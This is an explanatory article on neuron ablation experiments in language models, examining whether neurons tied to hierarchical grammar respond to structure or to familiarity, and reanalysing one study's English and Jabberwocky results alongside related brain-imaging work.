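# Telling sensitivity to unfamiliar input from sensitivity to structure in neuron-level experiments on language models

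## Why can a drop in accuracy be explained in more than one way?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until its predictions fit a large body of text. Nobody writes the rules of English into the model, yet after training it can usually distinguish a grammatical sentence, such as "the keys are on the table", from an ungrammatical one, such as "the keys is on the table". To find out how, researchers switch off a small part of the network and see which abilities suffer, much as neurologists study the effects of brain injuries. If accuracy on grammar questions falls, the missing part may have handled grammar. But the same drop could occur if that part only responded to how ordinary the text looked, or if it did neither and its removal disrupted the rest of the network.

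### Neurons, ablation and grammar tests

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Chapter" is usually a single token, while an invented word such as "swarbing" reaches the model as several, perhaps "sw", "arb" and "ing". A nonsense word is therefore a new combination of familiar tokens.

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, which each layer updates in turn. Here, a neuron is one number in such a vector, such as the 500th number that the twelfth layer computes for the token "chapter". Each layer computes several vectors, and studies differ in which ones they take neurons from.

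Ablating a neuron means replacing its value with one that carries no information about the input. For example, a neuron whose value was 3.7 for one sentence and −1.2 for the next might be set to 0 for every sentence. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this the simplest kind of intervention on a neural network and compare it to the study of brain lesions.

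The grammar tests use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) pairs the acceptable sentence "a woman reads a chapter" with the unacceptable "a woman reads chapter a". To get a grammaticality judgement from the model, the researcher puts one of these sentences into a prompt that asks whether it is acceptable, then checks whether "Yes" or "No" is the more probable next token. With equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, guessing scores 50%.

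### Structure and familiarity go together

The rules of human languages apply to phrases. In English, when "a woman reads a chapter" becomes "a chapter is read by a woman", "a chapter" moves as a block, as "a very long chapter" would. Linguists call such a grammar hierarchical because phrases sit inside larger phrases. The rules of a linear grammar use word positions instead. For example, the rule "insert 'doesn't' at position 5" yields "a woman reads a doesn't chapter". Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky argue that no human language could work like that.

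Suppose that ablating some neurons lowers accuracy on the hierarchical grammars but barely changes it on the linear ones. The neurons might respond to hierarchical structure, or they might respond to familiar input. Both explanations predict this result because, as Sankaranarayanan and colleagues themselves point out, training text is full of sentences that obey human grammar but would hardly ever contain sentences that obey position rules. Structure and familiarity are confounded, meaning that they vary together, so the experiment cannot show which one the neurons respond to.

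An input can be unfamiliar in its words, its word order, or the task it sets, which is easy to overlook. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues note that internet text rarely involves judging sentences by a position rule, and that the sentences themselves are improbable. A model would probably do worse on such questions even if it used one shared mechanism for every grammar. So an accuracy gap between the two kinds of grammar, measured before any neurons are switched off, is weak evidence about whether the model handles them separately.

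### One neuron, four explanations

In an invented example, a researcher replaces the value of a neuron N with its average over a broad sample of text. Accuracy on English grammar falls from 90% to 74%, and accuracy on position rules falls from 55% to 53%. These effects are exaggerated, since one neuron would rarely matter this much. The table shows how N might behave on four sentences under each of four explanations. The first two sentences form an English minimal pair. The last two form a pair for the rule "insert 'doesn't' at position 5", which only the third sentence follows.

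| Explanation, and what N's value follows | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural sensitivity: whether the words form complete phrases | high | low | low | low |
| Word-level familiarity: how common the words are | high | high | high | high |
| Sequence-level familiarity: how common the word order is | high | low | low | low |
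| General damage: neither grammar nor familiarity | steady | steady | steady | steady |

If N is sensitive to structure, a high value pushes the answer towards "Yes". Replacing N's value with the average gives good and bad English sentences the same push, so the model errs wherever the rest of its evidence was weak. N didn't help with the position rule even before the replacement, because its value was low for both the right and the wrong sentence. N would also be high for "the gar reads the mume", because the English rule applies whatever the words are.

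A neuron that tracks how familiar a sequence is gives the same values as the structural neuron on all four sentences, without any rule about phrases. English sentences almost never end in "a" or "the", so a neuron whose value is low after such an ending separates the English pair. Because the values match, no accuracy score on these sentences can distinguish the two neurons.

Word-level familiarity could also explain the selective drop, though less directly than the other two explanations. Both members of the English pair contain the same words, so N cannot favour one of them. But when the words are common, a high N could strengthen the influence of everything the network has stored about how those words combine. Ablation would weaken that influence. English judgements would then get worse, because they depended on that stored knowledge, while judgements about position rules would barely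 change, because the knowledge was not useful for them.

The remaining explanation is general damage, a loss of accuracy that comes from disturbing the model rather than from removing a specific function. Suppose N holds a steady value that later layers' computations depend on, and ablating it removes two-fifths of the model's above-chance accuracy on each grammar. Accuracy would fall by 16 points on English, which started 40 points above chance, and by 2 points on the position rules, which started 5 points above chance. These drops match the example, but English loses more only because it started further above chance.

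In real networks, a drop in accuracy may reflect general damage. Millière and Buckner recall the old finding of graceful degradation, in which performance tends to decline gradually as researchers disable units at random. Almost any sizeable damage therefore causes some loss. They add that this loss is hard to interpret because networks spread a concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent several concepts, so disabling one disturbs interactions across the whole network.

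The four explanations can also be true at the same time. A neuron may respond to phrase structure and also respond more strongly when the words are common, and a set of several thousand neurons may include some neurons that fit each explanation. An experiment can at best estimate how much of a drop each explanation accounts for.

### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers call something out of distribution when it lies outside the range that occurred during a model's training. In ablation studies, the phrase refers to two separate things.

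"Out of distribution" can describe a model's input or the values inside the network. "Chapter a reads a woman" is an out-of-distribution input, since hardly any text contains words in such an order. If a neuron's value always lies between 4 and 6 and a researcher sets it to 0, the later layers receive an off-distribution activation, a value that the model would never have produced by itself. Either can occur without the other. Zeroing a neuron while the model reads an ordinary English sentence creates an off-distribution activation on familiar input. When an intact model reads a nonsense sentence, the input is unfamiliar but the model produces all the activations itself.

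Unfamiliar input and abnormal activations raise different doubts about the same drop in accuracy. If the input is unfamiliar, the neurons may be responding to familiarity instead of structure, while abnormal activations may have damaged the model more generally. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out that when zeroing a unit lowers performance, the cause may be the unit's importance or the abnormal value, and the drop alone is not enough to tell which. Some replacement values do less harm than zero. Hanna and colleagues add that even a clean ablation identifies units the model needs for a task without establishing that those units are enough to perform it.

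### Where the designs come from

The comparison of real grammar with position rules comes from brain imaging. Musso and colleagues (2003) taught German speakers real rules from Italian and Japanese, languages they did not know, and invented rules that used the same vocabulary but depended on word position. Activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long linked to grammar, rose as people learned the real rules but not as they learned the invented ones. People also judged sentences more accurately under the real rules.

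Because the participants did not know the languages, neither the real nor the invented sentences were familiar to them as strings of words, although all of them had used a phrase-based language all their lives. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, who modelled their language-model experiment on this one, acknowledge that they cannot fully meet this condition, because their models' training text includes a good deal of Italian and Japanese. Familiarity is therefore a worse confound in the language model than in the human study.

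The nonsense sentences come from a second line of brain research. In *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) scanned 37 people as they processed four kinds of strings: sentences, scrambled lists of real words, Jabberwocky sentences and lists of non-words. A Jabberwocky sentence keeps English grammar but replaces the content words with invented ones, as in "the gou twuped the vag all lus rall". A non-word list, such as "boker desh he the driles ler cice fristy's", has neither grammar nor word meaning. The researchers used the contrast between sentences and non-word lists as a localizer, a comparison that finds the parts responding most differently to two kinds of input, and identified 13 candidate language regions. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* reports stronger responses to sentences than to non-words in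 six versions of the task, from passive reading to judging sentiment.

How the brain's language regions respond to Jabberwocky matters for the language-model work, but accounts of it tend to confuse a weaker response with a lack of sensitivity. The original studies support only the weaker response. In the 2010 scans, Fedorenko and colleagues found that the response to Jabberwocky fell between the responses to sentences and to non-word lists in most regions, and was reliably above the non-word response in 12 of the 13. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues make both claims, writing in one place that the regions are "not sensitive" to Jabberwocky sentences and in another that they activate "significantly less".

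Sankaranarayanan and colleagues cite a later study with finer timing for the claim. In *Neural correlate of the construction of sentence meaning*, Fedorenko, Scott and colleagues (2016) recorded from electrodes on the brain surface of epilepsy patients who read strings of eight words or non-words, one item at a time. The main analysis covers 51 electrodes in four patients, chosen because their response climbed steadily over a sentence; separate data from the same patients confirmed the climb. With Jabberwocky, the response rose over the first three items and then fell back, though its average was still above that for non-word lists. Jabberwocky did not produce the steady climb, which Fedorenko and colleagues attribute to the building of sentence meaning.

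Later experiments support this. In 2024 Shain, Kean and colleagues, in *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, showed people twelve-item strings made up of coherent chunks of different lengths. Every language region responded more to real words than to Jabberwocky. But in every region except the one in the angular gyrus, the response to Jabberwocky grew as the chunks got longer, so those regions are sensitive to structure even without meaning.

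The growth in response with chunk length also has a rival explanation, which closely resembles the one in the language-model work. Longer chunks of real text raised the response just as much when they did not form complete phrases, so phrase structure in the strict sense cannot drive the growth. Shain and colleagues suggest that a region specialised for language may need several coherent words before an input counts as language. On that view, short chunks produce a weak response because they poorly match the input the region is adapted to, and the response depends on that match as much as on grammar.

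Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024) come closer to separating the two explanations in *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*. They swapped the content words of normal sentences for other real words of the same grammatical type, which produced well-formed nonsense like Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The language regions responded to it about as strongly as to normal sentences. They responded weakly to backward sentences, which kept the same words and the same close neighbours. A full response therefore requires more than common words, but it doesn't require sensible meaning. However, the nonsense sentences are still partly familiar as sequences, because adjective, noun, verb is a very common order in English even when the particular words make no sense together, while a backward sentence breaks nearly every such pattern.

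The correction changes which results are informative for language models. Because the brain regions do respond to Jabberwocky, only more weakly, ablating a brain-like set of neurons should have a partial effect on nonsense sentences. Such an effect would set the neurons apart from the brain regions only if those regions did not respond to Jabberwocky at all. The measurements also differ, since a scanner or an electrode records how active a region is while someone reads, whereas an ablation measures what a model loses without certain neurons. A neuron's activity may not match its importance, because a model can depend on a neuron that is barely active and have no need for one that is very active.

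## How were neurons for grammar rules found and switched off?

In a study posted in January 2025, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues measured how well intact models judge real grammar and position rules, estimated which neurons those judgements depend on, and then switched those neurons off. A fourth experiment repeated the procedure with nonsense words.

### The sentences and the prompt

The experiments used six models that anyone can download: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network), Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion), Mistral v0.3 (7 billion), and Qwen 2 (0.5 billion and 1.5 billion).

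English, Italian and Japanese each have three hierarchical and three linear grammars, 18 in total. In every language, the hierarchical grammars are plain declaratives, sentences with a subordinate clause ("Sheela thinks that the woman reads the chapter") and passives. One linear grammar in each language inserts a negation word at a fixed position, and another reverses the whole sentence. The third inserts a question word in English, makes the first article agree with the last noun in Italian, and inserts a past-tense marker at position 4 in Japanese. Templates with seven verbs, at least five subjects and at least five objects yielded 1,106 sentence pairs for each grammar. Half the pairs supplied worked examples for the prompts, and the other half supplied test sentences.

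The researchers made unacceptable hierarchical sentences by swapping the last two words of acceptable ones. For the linear grammars that insert a word, they put that word at the end instead. For inversion, they reversed the sentence and then swapped the last two words.

| Grammar | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive (hierarchical) | a chapter is read by a woman | a chapter is read by woman a |
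| Question word (linear) | did a woman reads a when chapter? | did a woman reads a chapter when? |
| Inversion (linear) | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman |
| Last-noun agreement (linear, Italian) | un donna legge un capitolo | una donna legge un capitolo |

In English, every unacceptable hierarchical sentence ends in an article, so a model could judge all three grammars by the last word. The last word also identifies the correct sentence in the inversion grammar, but there the correct sentence is the one that ends in "a". In the Italian agreement grammar, the sentence labeled wrong is ordinary Italian for "a woman reads a chapter", while the one labeled right puts a masculine article before a feminine noun. The insertion rules don't require counting either, because the declaratives printed in the paper have five words, and a word inserted at position 5 always comes just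 before the last word.

The prompt explains, in English for all three languages, that each sentence either follows or breaks a grammar rule, but it doesn't state the rule. It then gives ten labelled examples, five grammatical and five ungrammatical in random order, followed by the test sentence. Each sentence is accompanied by the question "Is this sentence grammatical? Yes or No". The model has to work out the rule from the examples while its parameters stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues averaged the results of four trials, each with different examples.

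The labels agree with the plain meaning of the question for the hierarchical grammars but often conflict with it for the linear ones. For example, the model has to answer "Yes" when asked whether "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" is grammatical.

### What the intact models could do

Llama 3.1 8B scored 94% on English declaratives but 55% on English inversion, close to chance. Each figure in the table is the average accuracy over the three grammars of that kind.

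| Model | English hierarchical | English linear | Italian hierarchical | Italian linear | Japanese hierarchical | Japanese linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97% | 68% | 83% | 61% | 92% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 66% | 79% | 63% | 89% | 81% |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 87% | 62% | 73% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 67% | 70% | 61% | 74% | 66% |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 80% | 53% | 88% | 48% | 68% | 63% |
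| Qwen 2 0.5B | 68% | 63% | 60% | 57% | 57% | 55% |

Every model did better on the hierarchical grammars than on the linear ones. The difference is significant in English and Italian (p < 0.001) but not in Japanese (p = 0.2). A p-value below 0.001 means that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues note that the gap is wider in larger models and suggest that specialisation may increase with scale. But in English, the gap widens almost entirely because larger models score better on the hierarchical grammars. Llama 3.1 70B averages 68% on the linear grammars, compared with 63% for a model less than a hundredth of its size.

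These models can handle position rules, since Llama 3.1 70B scored 99% on both Japanese negation and Japanese past tense. A preference for ordinary sentence endings may explain part of this. Japanese sentences normally end in a verb, and in the past-tense grammar only the correct sentence does, so the preference favors the right answer. In the Italian agreement grammar, a preference for ordinary Italian favors the wrong answer, and no model scored above 51%. On English inversion, where the incorrect sentence has the more natural ending, the smallest model did best, with 69%.

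In the abstract of a 2024 workshop version, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also reported surprisal, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Surprisal was either lower for the hierarchical grammars than for the linear ones or about the same for both. One would expect lower surprisal if the hierarchical sentences were more familiar.

### The effect of a single neuron

Each layer of these models has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Each part outputs a vector, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues count every number in these vectors as a neuron. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with two output vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it has 262,144 neurons by this count.

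To estimate how much a neuron matters, they compared its values on the two sentences of a minimal pair. Let t be the test sentence "a woman reads a chapter" and t′ its partner "a woman reads chapter a". The correct answer for t is "Yes" and the incorrect answer is "No". The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, which determines the token's probability. The quantity m is the logit of the incorrect answer minus the logit of the correct answer. It is negative when the model is right, and it rises as the model moves towards the mistake. For a neuron z, with value z_t on the test sentence and z_t′ on its partner, the indirect effect (IE) is:

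IE = m(t | do(z_t = z_t′)) − m(t)

Here m(t) comes from an ordinary run on the test sentence. For do(z_t = z_t′), the researcher uses activation patching, which means running the model on t again, setting the neuron to the value it had on t′, and letting the later layers compute as usual. If the neuron was helping the model answer correctly, patching it raises m and the indirect effect is positive.

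In an invented example, the logits for t are 3.0 for "Yes" and 1.0 for "No", so m(t) = 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0. The neuron's value is 0.8 on t and −0.4 on t′. When the researcher sets it to −0.4 on t, the logits change to 2.70 for "Yes" and 1.15 for "No", so m becomes −1.55. The indirect effect is −1.55 − (−2.0) = 0.45.

An exact measurement needs a separate run for every neuron, which means 262,144 runs for each sentence pair in Llama 3.1 8B. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore used a cheaper estimate called attribution patching:

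IE ≈ ∇_z m|_t × (z_t′ − z_t)

The gradient, ∇_z m|_t, is the rate at which m changes when the neuron's value increases slightly during the run on t. If the gradient in the example is −0.30, the estimate is −0.30 × (−0.4 − 0.8) = 0.36. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant from 0.8 to −0.4. In the example it does not, so the estimate is a fifth below the true value of 0.45. One run on each sentence gives the values of all neurons, and one backward pass, the calculation used to adjust the network during training, gives all the gradients.

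The models process text from left to right, so a neuron has the same values at "a woman reads" in both sentences, and z_t′ − z_t is zero there. Its score therefore depends only on its values at the swapped words and everything after them in the prompt.

### How accurate is the estimate?

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues justify attribution patching by saying that it correlates almost perfectly with the exact effect in typical cases, though less well in the first and last layers. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that attribution patching was the best of the fast methods they tested, but also identified two ways it misses important components.

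The estimate can fail when a component feeds into a function that is flat near the component's current value and steep further away, because the gradient at the current value is close to zero. This mainly affects the values that determine which tokens attention draws on, which are not among the neurons in the grammar study. A more relevant problem for that study is that a neuron can influence the answer both directly and through later layers. If the two influences nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can make the estimate far too small. Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to shortlist components and then measuring those exactly, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report no such check.

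More recent measurements are mixed. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the six models in the grammar study. Attention heads are larger units than single neurons, and the three tasks did not involve grammar judgements. For the five most important heads, the average error was between 20% and 53% of the range of the true effects. Most of the error arose in the layers after the head. But such errors grow with the size of the change, and swapping one number is a much smaller change than swapping a whole head's output.

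The closest test to the grammar study is more reassuring. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) examined single MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B, including on subject-verb agreement. For agreement, exactly measuring the 32 top-ranked neurons in a layer, out of as many as 14,336, reduced the remaining error to 1% of the total effect. Recalling facts required 5,664. Unlike the grammar study, this test used neurons inside the MLP rather than at its output, and the task was to choose a verb form rather than answer "Yes" or "No". Still, attribution patching seems to work comparatively well for grammar, and correcting a few dozen neurons at the top of a ranking would seldom change which ones make the top 1%.

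### Building the two sets

For each grammar, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues kept the 1% of attention neurons and the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest estimated effects, which is about 1,310 of each in Llama 3.1 8B. They then calculated the overlap between each pair of grammars, meaning the percentage of selected neurons the two share.

Two hierarchical grammars shared significantly more neurons than a hierarchical and a linear grammar did (p < 0.001), though the sizes of the overlaps appear only in charts. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also report that all the average overlaps differ significantly from zero, but this is a weak test because two unrelated selections would share about 1% of their neurons by chance. They say the pattern holds in English, Italian and Japanese. However, the appendix lists identical test statistics for all three languages, which separate tests would be very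 unlikely to produce, so the support for each language comes from the charts.

Linear grammars shared few neurons with each other unless they used the same rule in different languages, as with inversion. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues take this as a sign that overlap reflects structural similarity. But all the unacceptable sentences in the hierarchical grammars come from one operation, swapping the last two words, while those in the linear grammars come from several. Neurons that respond to a misplaced final word would also produce a high overlap among the hierarchical grammars.

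The H set contains every neuron that ranked in the top 1% for at least one hierarchical grammar, and the L set contains every neuron that did so for at least one linear grammar. L was about twice as large as H because the linear grammars share so few neurons. As a made-up example, three lists of 1,000 neurons might combine into 1,400 distinct neurons if they overlap heavily and 2,800 if they hardly overlap.

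Removing twice as many neurons would probably do more damage whatever their function, so the researchers cut L to the size of H in each layer. If H had 50 neurons in layer 12 and L had 120, they kept the 50 in L with the largest estimated effects. As a baseline, they also drew 50 neurons at random from the same layer.

Matching by layer controls for the possibility that some layers are more fragile than others, but it also forces L to have the same distribution across layers as H. If judgements about position rules depend mostly on a layer where H has few neurons, matching discards some of L's most important neurons, and switching off the rest will harm those judgements less than switching off all of L would.

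### Switching the sets off

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues switched a neuron off by replacing its value with an average rather than zero. They took the average over training examples from the grammar being judged, separately for each token position. Suppose a neuron's value at the last word is 0.8 in acceptable sentences and −0.4 in unacceptable ones. If both kinds are equally common, the average is 0.2, and the neuron is set to 0.2 at the last word of every sentence. Averaging by position works best when a given position always holds the same part of the prompt. A word that splits into more tokens than usual shifts everything after it, and the researchers do not explain in the paper how they handled this.

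Each model repeated the judgement task with H, L and the random set switched off in turn. The researchers report relative changes in accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 72% is a change of −20%.

The main text reports a double dissociation, in which removing H harms hierarchical judgements more than removing L does, and the reverse holds for linear judgements. The 2024 workshop abstract also claims selective losses for both kinds of grammar. The average changes appear only in a chart. The appendix gives significance tests, which support only the claim about hierarchical judgements.

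| Sentences judged | H removed against L removed | Comparisons in which removing H cost more | H removed against random | L removed against random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English hierarchical | p < 0.001 | 90% | p < 0.001 | p = 0.01 |
| Italian hierarchical | p < 0.001 | 80% | p < 0.001 | p = 0.01 |
| Japanese hierarchical | p = 0.01 | 76% | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| English linear | p = 0.73 | 46% | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
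| Italian linear | p = 0.33 | 40% | p = 0.85 | p = 0.03 |
| Japanese linear | p = 0.06 | 69% | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |

The percentages are derived from the published Mann-Whitney U statistics. The test compares every accuracy change in one group with every change in the other, counting a tie as half. The p-values are consistent with groups of 18 changes, one for each combination of six models and three grammars, which gives 324 comparisons.

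On hierarchical sentences, removing H clearly did more harm than removing L. But the researchers had chosen the neurons in H for their estimated effect on those judgements, so this result mostly confirms that the selection worked. The linear sentences are the harder test of specialisation, because removing L should do more harm there. In English and Italian it did so only slightly more often than not. In Japanese, removing H did more harm, and the difference was close to significant. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the two removals do not differ significantly on linear grammars, but they state the double dissociation in the main text without that qualification.

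Each set also matters for the other kind of grammar. Removing L harmed hierarchical judgements more than removing random neurons did in all three languages, and removing H harmed linear judgements more than removing random neurons did in English and Japanese. Some neurons in both sets may support the task in general, for example by helping the model use the worked examples or choose between "Yes" and "No". A model with no separate mechanism for position rules could produce the same results, because its L set would consist largely of these general-purpose neurons.

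The linear half of the double dissociation is unproven, even with real words, but the data do not rule it out. H and L may still differ in how much they matter for linear judgements, because a test with 18 values in each group can miss a moderate difference. The values are also not independent, since each model contributes three of them. The models had little accuracy to lose on linear sentences. Averaged over the six models, accuracy in English was 84% on hierarchical sentences and 63% on linear ones, so a fall to chance would be a relative change of −40% for hierarchical sentences but only −21% for linear ones. Cutting L to match H may also have hidden part of the effect.

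The results also vary between models. Both Llama 3.1 models, Mistral and Qwen 2 1.5B showed the selective pattern, while Llama 2 and Qwen 2 0.5B lost similar amounts of accuracy whichever set of neurons the researchers removed. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that specialisation may grow with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Parameter count cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2 1.5B showed the pattern and has only about a fifth as many parameters as Llama 2.

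They also use training text to explain the Japanese results, where the selective pattern appeared only some of the time. The models had seen less Japanese, so they may have developed less specialised neurons for its grammar. But the same result would be expected if the neurons responded to familiarity rather than grammar, since a model that has read less Japanese would also be worse at recognising which Japanese word orders are common.

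## What happened when real words were replaced with nonsense words?

With real words, the H neurons mattered more than the L neurons for judging hierarchical sentences, but the hierarchical sentences were also the familiar ones. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried to separate structure from familiarity by using nonsense words. A sentence like "a wug ungos the snorfle" follows English grammar, but hardly any training text would contain it. If neurons found with ordinary English still matter for judging it, they can't be responding only to familiar vocabulary.

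### The nonsense sentences

The experiment used nonsense versions of the six English grammars, called Jabberwocky, with prompts like the English ones. The researchers again measured accuracy and searched for the most important neurons. They then switched off neurons they had found with real English to see how this affected judgements of Jabberwocky.

The paper describes a one-to-one mapping from all the words in the English grammars to nonce words, but its printed examples replace only the nouns, verbs and names. They keep "a", "the", "that", "is", "by", "did", "when" and "doesn't", along with English endings, as in "ungos" and "snugoed". The description is probably imprecise, since the Jabberwocky sentences in the brain studies also keep their small grammatical words, and without those words there would be little English grammar left to judge. Still, if the full dataset matches the printed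 examples, it contains the most common English words.

One pair in the printed table also has a stray "reads" in its unacceptable sentence. The acceptable sentence is "Gomu herdles that the blincos stoffle the pelunko", and the unacceptable one is "Gomu herdles that the blincos stoffle reads pelunko the". If the dataset has the same error, a model could reject the second sentence because it has an extra verb.

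The nonsense sentences still have some meaning, because the experiment removes the meanings of individual words but leaves the meaning that grammar contributes. After reading the poem "Jabberwocky" in *Through the Looking-Glass*, Alice can tell that somebody killed something. Similarly, a reader of "a wug ungos the snorfle" knows that one thing is doing something to another.

### What familiarity would predict

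Sankaranarayanan and colleagues started from the premise that the brain's language regions are not sensitive to Jabberwocky, which overstates recordings that showed a weaker response. They then supposed that the H neurons really respond to familiar language and the L neurons to unfamiliar language. From this they derived three predictions:

- Models should judge hierarchical and linear Jabberwocky about equally well.
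- Hierarchical English and hierarchical Jabberwocky should share few neurons, so removing the English H neurons should do little to Jabberwocky judgements.
- Removing the English L neurons should harm Jabberwocky judgements more than removing the English H neurons.

These predictions assume that nonsense words make a sentence unfamiliar in every respect. But "a wug ungos the snorfle" still follows the order article, noun, verb, article, noun, which is one of the most common in English. A neuron that tracks word order could treat it much like "a woman reads the chapter". So the predictions follow from word-level familiarity but not from sequence-level familiarity, as the table shows.

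| Measurement on Jabberwocky | Word-level familiarity | Sequence-level familiarity | Structural sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | about equal | hierarchical higher | hierarchical higher |
| Neurons that hierarchical English and hierarchical Jabberwocky share | few | many | many |
| Removing English H or L, hierarchical sentences | L does more harm | H does more harm | H does more harm |
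| Removing English H or L, linear sentences | L does more harm | L does more harm | L does more harm |

The last two columns are identical. Whatever the results, this experiment could count against word-level familiarity but couldn't choose between sequence-level familiarity and structure.

### Accuracy on Jabberwocky

Accuracy ranged from 53% to 89% on the hierarchical grammars and from 45% to 73% on the linear ones. The averages below are over the six models.

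| Grammar | English, average | Jabberwocky, average | Jabberwocky, lowest to highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declarative (hierarchical) | 86% | 65% | 57% to 70% |
| Subordinate clause (hierarchical) | 81% | 60% | 53% to 64% |
| Passive (hierarchical) | 85% | 72% | 60% to 89% |
| Negation (linear) | 67% | 61% | 45% to 73% |
| Inversion (linear) | 63% | 59% | 52% to 66% |
| Question word (linear) | 59% | 50% | 45% to 55% |

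The accuracy gap between the two kinds of grammar shrank from about 20 points in English to 9 in Jabberwocky, but it remained in all six models. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that it may have shrunk because accuracy was closer to chance. They say the remaining gap is too small to confidently reject the prediction of equal accuracy.

The evidence against equal accuracy is stronger than they acknowledge. The Mann-Whitney test they used for the English accuracies gives a p-value of about 0.003 on the published Jabberwocky accuracies, and the hierarchical figure is higher in 79% of comparisons. As before, the figures are not independent, so the true p-value is probably higher.

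Hierarchical accuracy fell from 34 points above chance in English to 16 points above chance in Jabberwocky. The grammar was the same, so more than half of the models' above-chance accuracy depended on real content words. Some of the fall could be a change in how readily the models answer "Yes". The prompt asks whether the sentence is grammatical, and a model might lean towards "No" for anything full of invented words. A model that always answers "No" scores 50%, even if it is consistently less confident in that answer when the sentence is grammatical. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether the models became worse at distinguishing the sentences or only less likely to call them grammatical.

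Accuracy also fell by different amounts across the three hierarchical grammars. In the printed examples, four of the seven words in the passive sentence are real, compared with two of five in the declarative and three of eight in the subordinate. Jabberwocky accuracy has the same ranking, with the passive highest and the subordinate lowest, whereas the three English averages were within five points of each other. Three grammars are too few to establish a trend, but this is the ranking one would expect if the models relied on the remaining real words.

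### Which neurons the grammars share

When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues repeated the search for important neurons, they found that hierarchical English and hierarchical Jabberwocky shared many of them. The sizes of the overlaps appear only in charts, but the test statistics indicate how consistent the pattern was. The overlap between the two hierarchical grammars was larger than the overlap between linear English and hierarchical Jabberwocky in 97% of comparisons (p < 0.001), and larger than the overlap between linear English and linear Jabberwocky in 83% (p < 0.001). These results clearly contradict the word-level familiarity explanation, which predicts that hierarchical English and hierarchical Jabberwocky would share few important neurons.

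The tests within Jabberwocky need more care. Each one compares 108 overlaps of one kind with 108 of another. Six models, two types of neuron (attention and MLP) and nine combinations of grammars make 108, but three of the nine combinations of hierarchical grammars pair a grammar with itself, which always gives an overlap of 100%. The published statistic for hierarchical pairs against linear pairs is 8,424, exactly the value that would result if the researchers included the self-pairings and every pair of different hierarchical grammars overlapped more than every pair of different linear grammars.

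Removing the self-pairings barely affects the hierarchical result but eliminates the linear one. In 99% of comparisons, two different hierarchical grammars shared more neurons than a hierarchical and a linear grammar did. The same was true of two different linear grammars in only 50% of comparisons, which is no difference, even though the published p-value is below 0.001.

If the L neurons responded to unfamiliar language in general, the same neurons should have mattered for all three linear grammars, and nothing in the overlaps suggests that they did. However, the models averaged 50% on the question-word grammar, so its neurons were ranked on a judgement that the models couldn't make. The top 1% for that grammar is probably mostly noise and wouldn't be expected to overlap with the top 1% for any other grammar in particular.

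### Switching off the English neurons

When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ablated the English H neurons, accuracy on hierarchical Jabberwocky fell more than when they ablated the English L neurons (p = 0.004) or random neurons (p < 0.001). This ablation is the most informative part of the experiment because the researchers had chosen the neurons using other words, so the result does more than confirm that the selection worked, unlike the all-English version.

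The next table gives the results for neurons found with English and for neurons found with Jabberwocky. As before, each percentage is the share of comparisons in which the set named first did more harm.

| Neurons found with | Sentences judged | H against L | H against random | L against random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Jabberwocky hierarchical | 79% (p = 0.004) | 97% (p < 0.001) | 79% (p = 0.003) |
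| English | Jabberwocky linear | 42% (p = 0.41) | 68% (p = 0.07) | 73% (p = 0.02) |
| Jabberwocky | Jabberwocky hierarchical | 90% (p < 0.001) | 96% (p < 0.001) | 59% (p = 0.34) |
| Jabberwocky | Jabberwocky linear | 39% (p = 0.27) | 74% (p = 0.01) | 86% (p < 0.001) |

On hierarchical sentences, the English H neurons did more harm than the L neurons in 79% of comparisons, compared with 90% for the neurons chosen for Jabberwocky. Much of the English H neurons' selectivity therefore carried over to the nonsense words.

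On linear sentences, removing H and removing L did not have significantly different effects on accuracy (p = 0.41). Linear sentences also gave the weaker result in the English experiment, and the reason may be the same, since models that average 57% have little accuracy to lose. Every explanation in the table of predictions predicts that removing L does more harm here, so the null result doesn't favour any of them. The Jabberwocky experiment, like the English one, therefore produced only half of a double dissociation.

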